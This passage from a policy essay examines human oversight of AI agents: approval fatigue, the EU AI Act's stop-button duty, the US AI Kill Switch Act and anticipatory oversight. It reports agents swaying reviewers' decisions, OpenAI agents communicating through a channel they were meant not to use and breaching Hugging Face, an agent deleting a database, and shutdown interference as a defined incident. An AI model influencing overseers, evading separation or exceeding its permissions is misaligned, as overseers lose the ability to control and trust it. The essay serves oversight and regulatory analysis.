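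By this argument, auto mode could leave a user badly prepared for the few questions that remain. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks the user to judge a command that the classifier has flagged as dangerous, though the user may not have looked at the session for an hour. The user has more time for each question than before but may understand less about what led to it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions and may count an approval as a success. If tired users approve whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, training could reward agents for producing that. The paper presents this as a risk, not as something observed in a particular coding agent.

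One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act while its plan is already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the new task. The evidence for lasting harm is also still limited. Some comes from self-reports or from studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, rather than from following overseers of coding agents over several years.

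The two positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues do not want people to approve every action either. They recommend explicit checks before consequential steps and automated checks for properties that need no judgement. They also suggest "batch review", in which the agent finishes a coherent piece of work before a person examines all the changes together. A company could combine these measures with the classifier. Their main addition to Anthropic's approach is a demand to protect the reviewer's ability, for example through breaks, rotating duties and regular practice without AI.

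Reviewing larger pieces of work has its own weakness, because the agent can influence the reviewer's decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 experienced analysts evaluated data with a coding agent. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin toss determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

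Both options were defensible, so the analysts were not wrong to agree, and they might have resisted a plan to delete a database. But the result weakens the case for treating a person's approval of a plan as an independent judgement. As one remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose that people record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. This takes time, so it is better suited to a few important choices than to every plan.

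Leaving people to intervene when necessary also assumes that they can. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. It also reports that users of five of the 30, including two browser agents, could not easily intervene between sending a request and receiving the result. If those five agents had no approval prompts, people could do little except read the result.

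Companies also need to know whether the checks they keep are working. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says the team looks for the smallest amount of human review that doesn't lead to more incidents or more reverted changes. This target is practical, but it misses errors that nobody has discovered yet, and it could miss a gradual loss of skill until a difficult case reveals it.

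A more direct method is to plant mistakes and see whether reviewers catch them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends doing this with proposals that look harmless but contain a serious error, and blocking them from running even if someone approves them. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers approve everything automatically, the agent is in practice working without review, even if company policy requires it. Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers used the same principle, and a company could repeat it with its own developers on code they know and care about.

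## Legal duties to provide a way to stop

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves which of their coding agents' commands need approval. The European Union's AI Act will require a way to stop some other AI systems, but only those it classes as high-risk. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to monitor the system, understand its limits, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Under Article 14(4)(e), the overseer must also be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

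Halting in a safe state is the hard part of the requirement. A button that cut the power to a humanoid robot would halt it, but not in a safe state if the robot then fell on someone. The Act doesn't define "safe state". In his article *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez writes that the Act also leaves open who may order a stop and what evidence they need.

"A similar procedure" is best read as a stop external to the model, because the Act's preamble says that high-risk systems should have built-in constraints they cannot override. The preamble only guides interpretation, but it clearly supports this reading over the literal one, which might include typing a stop message to the model.

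Under the Act, the provider must supply the means of stopping the system, and the deployer, the company that uses the system, must appoint a competent person to oversee it. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the authorities. The authorities can have a system withdrawn from the market, but they have no power to operate the stop control themselves. They may also hear of a problem late, since providers have up to 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 days if someone has died. These deadlines, which suit product recalls, are too long for an agent that can delete a database in seconds.

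### When the duty applies and to which agents

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that on 29 June member states gave final approval to a postponement. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

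Even then, many agents will fall outside the duty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws. It can also be high-risk because of its intended use in one of eight areas, including education and the administration of justice.

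*AI Agents Under EU Law* applies these rules to common types of agent. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, and one that handles invoices becomes high-risk if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. For coding agents, the paper lists only transparency duties under the AI Act. Under this classification, an agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would not need an Article 14 stop, and Summer Yue's email agent probably wouldn't either. The Act sorts systems mainly by their purpose, so the duty may not cover an agent that has a harmless purpose but dangerous permissions.

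Providers also lack detailed instructions. By early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents, and the draft technical standard on human oversight had not reached public consultation.

### The emergency stop in machinery law

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and is much more specific. A machine must normally have an emergency stop that is easy to see and quick to reach. The stop must end the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks, and work in every operating mode. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. As in ISO 13850, the emergency stop backs up other safeguards and cannot replace them.

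The Regulation exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. Article 14 has no such exemption. Its general requirement for effective oversight might rule out a stop button that always works too late, but a provider could also include one only to show compliance.

These rules suit physical hazards. The danger usually ends when the machine stops moving, and it is usually near the machine, so the button can go where people are at risk and anyone present can press it. But stopping a software agent often requires an account and a password. *The Law of Stop* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account.

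Even a good stop button works only if someone presses it. In February 2026, an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, trapped a man by his clothing. According to *The Law of Stop*, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One later case can't prove that the campaign worked, but telling people about a stop button costs little.

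A robot controlled by AI may fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) advises companies to check whether the Machinery Regulation affects how they should comply with the AI Act.

### Six places to stop a running agent

An industrial robot has one safety circuit, whereas an agent may run on several companies' computers. *The Law of Stop* lists six places where someone could interrupt it:

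| Place | Who usually controls it | What a stop there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Other systems may still carry out instructions already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The agent's program may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
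| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls limit who can buy chips, but not what existing chips do |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects elsewhere remain, and logs may be damaged |

Stopping the agent in any of these ways does not undo what it has already done outside its own program. Sent messages, orders, payments and changes to records remain, including changes to the deployer's own databases.

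The list is incomplete. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately during a test exchanged messages through a shared store of software components. Cutting that channel would have been another way to interrupt them.

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam are aimed at a system in operation. None provides for stopping an agent at several places at once, and none in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

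He also had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. In 632 incidents, a stop would have been possible but was absent, and in 506 of these the missing element was mainly legal, such as the authority to intervene. In incidents involving physical harm or agents, the technical means were usually missing instead. This supports a duty to build a stop into agents, although agents made up only about a tenth of the incidents. The 80% figure is weaker evidence, because an incident that someone stopped early is less likely to be reported.

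### When the instructions have already left

Suppose a company uses an agent to screen 300 job applications, which makes the agent high-risk under the AI Act. By 17:20 the agent has assessed 200 applicants and set another company's recruitment platform to email rejections to 180 of them at 18:00. A recruiter then notices that the agent has rejected everyone with a gap in their CV, and presses stop.

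The stop spares the remaining 100 applicants but doesn't cancel the 180 rejections already waiting on the platform's server. The recruiter has 40 minutes to cancel them, and some ways of stopping the agent would make this harder. Revoking the agent's access to the platform would prevent cancellation if only the agent's account can cancel. Shutting down the agent's server could destroy the list of people it rejected.

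The recruiter should therefore stop new assessments, save the list, cancel the emails and only then close the account. *The Law of Stop* found no law that sets out such a sequence. If the platform offers no way to cancel the emails, the recruiter has to find someone at the platform who can cancel them. Article 14 puts no duty on a company that only sends the emails.

It is debatable whether the agent has halted in a safe state at 17:20. The provider could argue that it has, since the agent is doing nothing. A stricter reading would also take into account the instructions the agent has left behind, and this seems closer to the purpose of the rule. After 18:00 the company can apologise and reopen the applications, but it can't help an applicant who accepted a worse job that evening because of the email.

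The Singapore Consensus, a non-binding report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), takes the broader view that interrupting an agent includes reversing its effects where necessary as well as halting it. By that standard, the recruiter still has to undo the agent's effects where necessary after stopping it. The report lists interruptibility as one of ten principles for managing agents. Human oversight is a separate principle, which makes sense because an automatic monitor can also interrupt an agent.

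### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress is aimed at the model provider. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to be able to take four measures:

- stop inference, meaning the running of a trained model;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
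- shut the system down.

The sponsor's draft covers a system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the four measures. Such incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, a loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

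Shutting down a widely used model would interrupt every agent that depends on it, including those in the middle of a task they can't safely abandon. The draft partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of letting dependent operations switch to a backup or an earlier version of the system. A company under an order would also have to preserve the model and its operating records, which would help investigators.

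The Secretary could use the emergency power only after determining that an incident has occurred and consulting two other officials, and companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The power could therefore limit harm that continues for days, but not prevent a single fast action.

The bill might also not have covered the breach that preceded it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

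In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If Congress does not, the bill's supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Whether people can oversee many small actions

All these stops depend on someone knowing when to use them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) doubt that people can know this when an agent takes many small actions. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved each reply, she would gain little from the agent. If she reviewed only the overall pattern, she might discover too late that it had kept declining a student's requests for supervision. Each refusal could be reasonable if she had something more urgent scheduled, so no single refusal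 would give her a reason to stop the agent.

Baum and colleagues propose doing much of the overseeing beforehand. The user writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must ask her. Afterwards, she inspects the agent's record and revises what she wrote. For instance, she might decide that a student's second request in a month always comes to her. Baum and colleagues argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14. They would keep interruption, since the conditions set in advance determine when a person steps in.

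Anthropic let a Claude model run an office vending machine, and it made many small mistakes. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A person watching might have let any one of these sales pass. A minimum price enforced by the till would have prevented the losses on the cubes without anyone watching. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

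The opposing view is that people can still oversee such an agent while it works if it asks for confirmation before serious actions and can undo most others. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals for coding agents, described in the previous section, take a similar approach. If the research group's agent handled 40 messages an hour for eight hours and held 5% of them for approval, its user would have 16 decisions a day instead of 320. Holding the other replies for an hour would let her cancel mistakes she noticed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says that a provider's basic task is to inventory all of the agent's external actions, and that inventory would also show which actions to hold.

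Confirmation and undo would probably not have helped the student, because declining a meeting looks harmless and is easy to reverse. Rules written beforehand can fail in cases where confirmation would help. The user may not have thought to write a rule about a stranger who poses as a colleague and asks for an unpublished paper, but having to approve every outgoing attachment would give her a chance to notice. An agent of this kind needs both, so the overseer has to decide how to divide limited time between writing rules and answering questions.

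Automated monitors may recognise some harmful patterns earlier than people do. *The Law of Stop* cites a study in which a monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. If each step takes five seconds, the warning comes about 19 seconds ahead. Someone busy with something else could easily miss it, but a program could hold the next action until that person looked.

Baum and colleagues concede that rules and inspection records can create an illusion of control if nobody takes them seriously. They also say the evidence on agents in use suggests that today's systems don't meet the conditions their approach requires. They conclude that if such oversight is necessary for high-risk agents, companies should postpone those uses until the systems meet the conditions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reaches a similar conclusion about high-risk agents whose behaviour changes in ways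 nobody can trace.

### Who takes the blame

A duty to appoint an overseer also creates someone to blame. Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang use the term "liability sponge" for a person who is held responsible for an automated system without really controlling it. *The Law of Stop* also cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight. Green concluded that the policies make the use of algorithms look legitimate by relying on a check that people can't perform.

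Article 14 could have this effect, because once a system has a stop button and a named overseer, an investigator can always ask why the overseer didn't press it. At PocketOS, pressing a stop button after the agent had sent its command would not have saved the database. Blaming an overseer would have distracted from the token's broad permissions and the lack of a delay before deletion.

Baum and colleagues try to separate the duty to explain from blame. The person who set the agent's rules owes an explanation to anyone the agent harmed, even if she could not have foreseen the harm. She deserves blame only if she can offer neither a justification nor an excuse. If her rules were reasonable and the agent failed to follow them, the provider has to answer for that failure.

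This distinction is fair, but it may be hard to maintain inside a company that wants to protect itself. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer may restrict the rules an overseer can write, and leave open who should pay compensation.

The timing condition from the first section offers a more concrete test. Before blaming an overseer, an investigator should establish whether an attentive person could have detected the fault and stopped the system before harm became unavoidable. If not, responsibility lies with whoever chose the agent's speed and permissions and decided what it could undo. By this test, it was reasonable to put some blame on the operator in the Tempe crash, although Uber's decisions had made the operator's lapse more likely.
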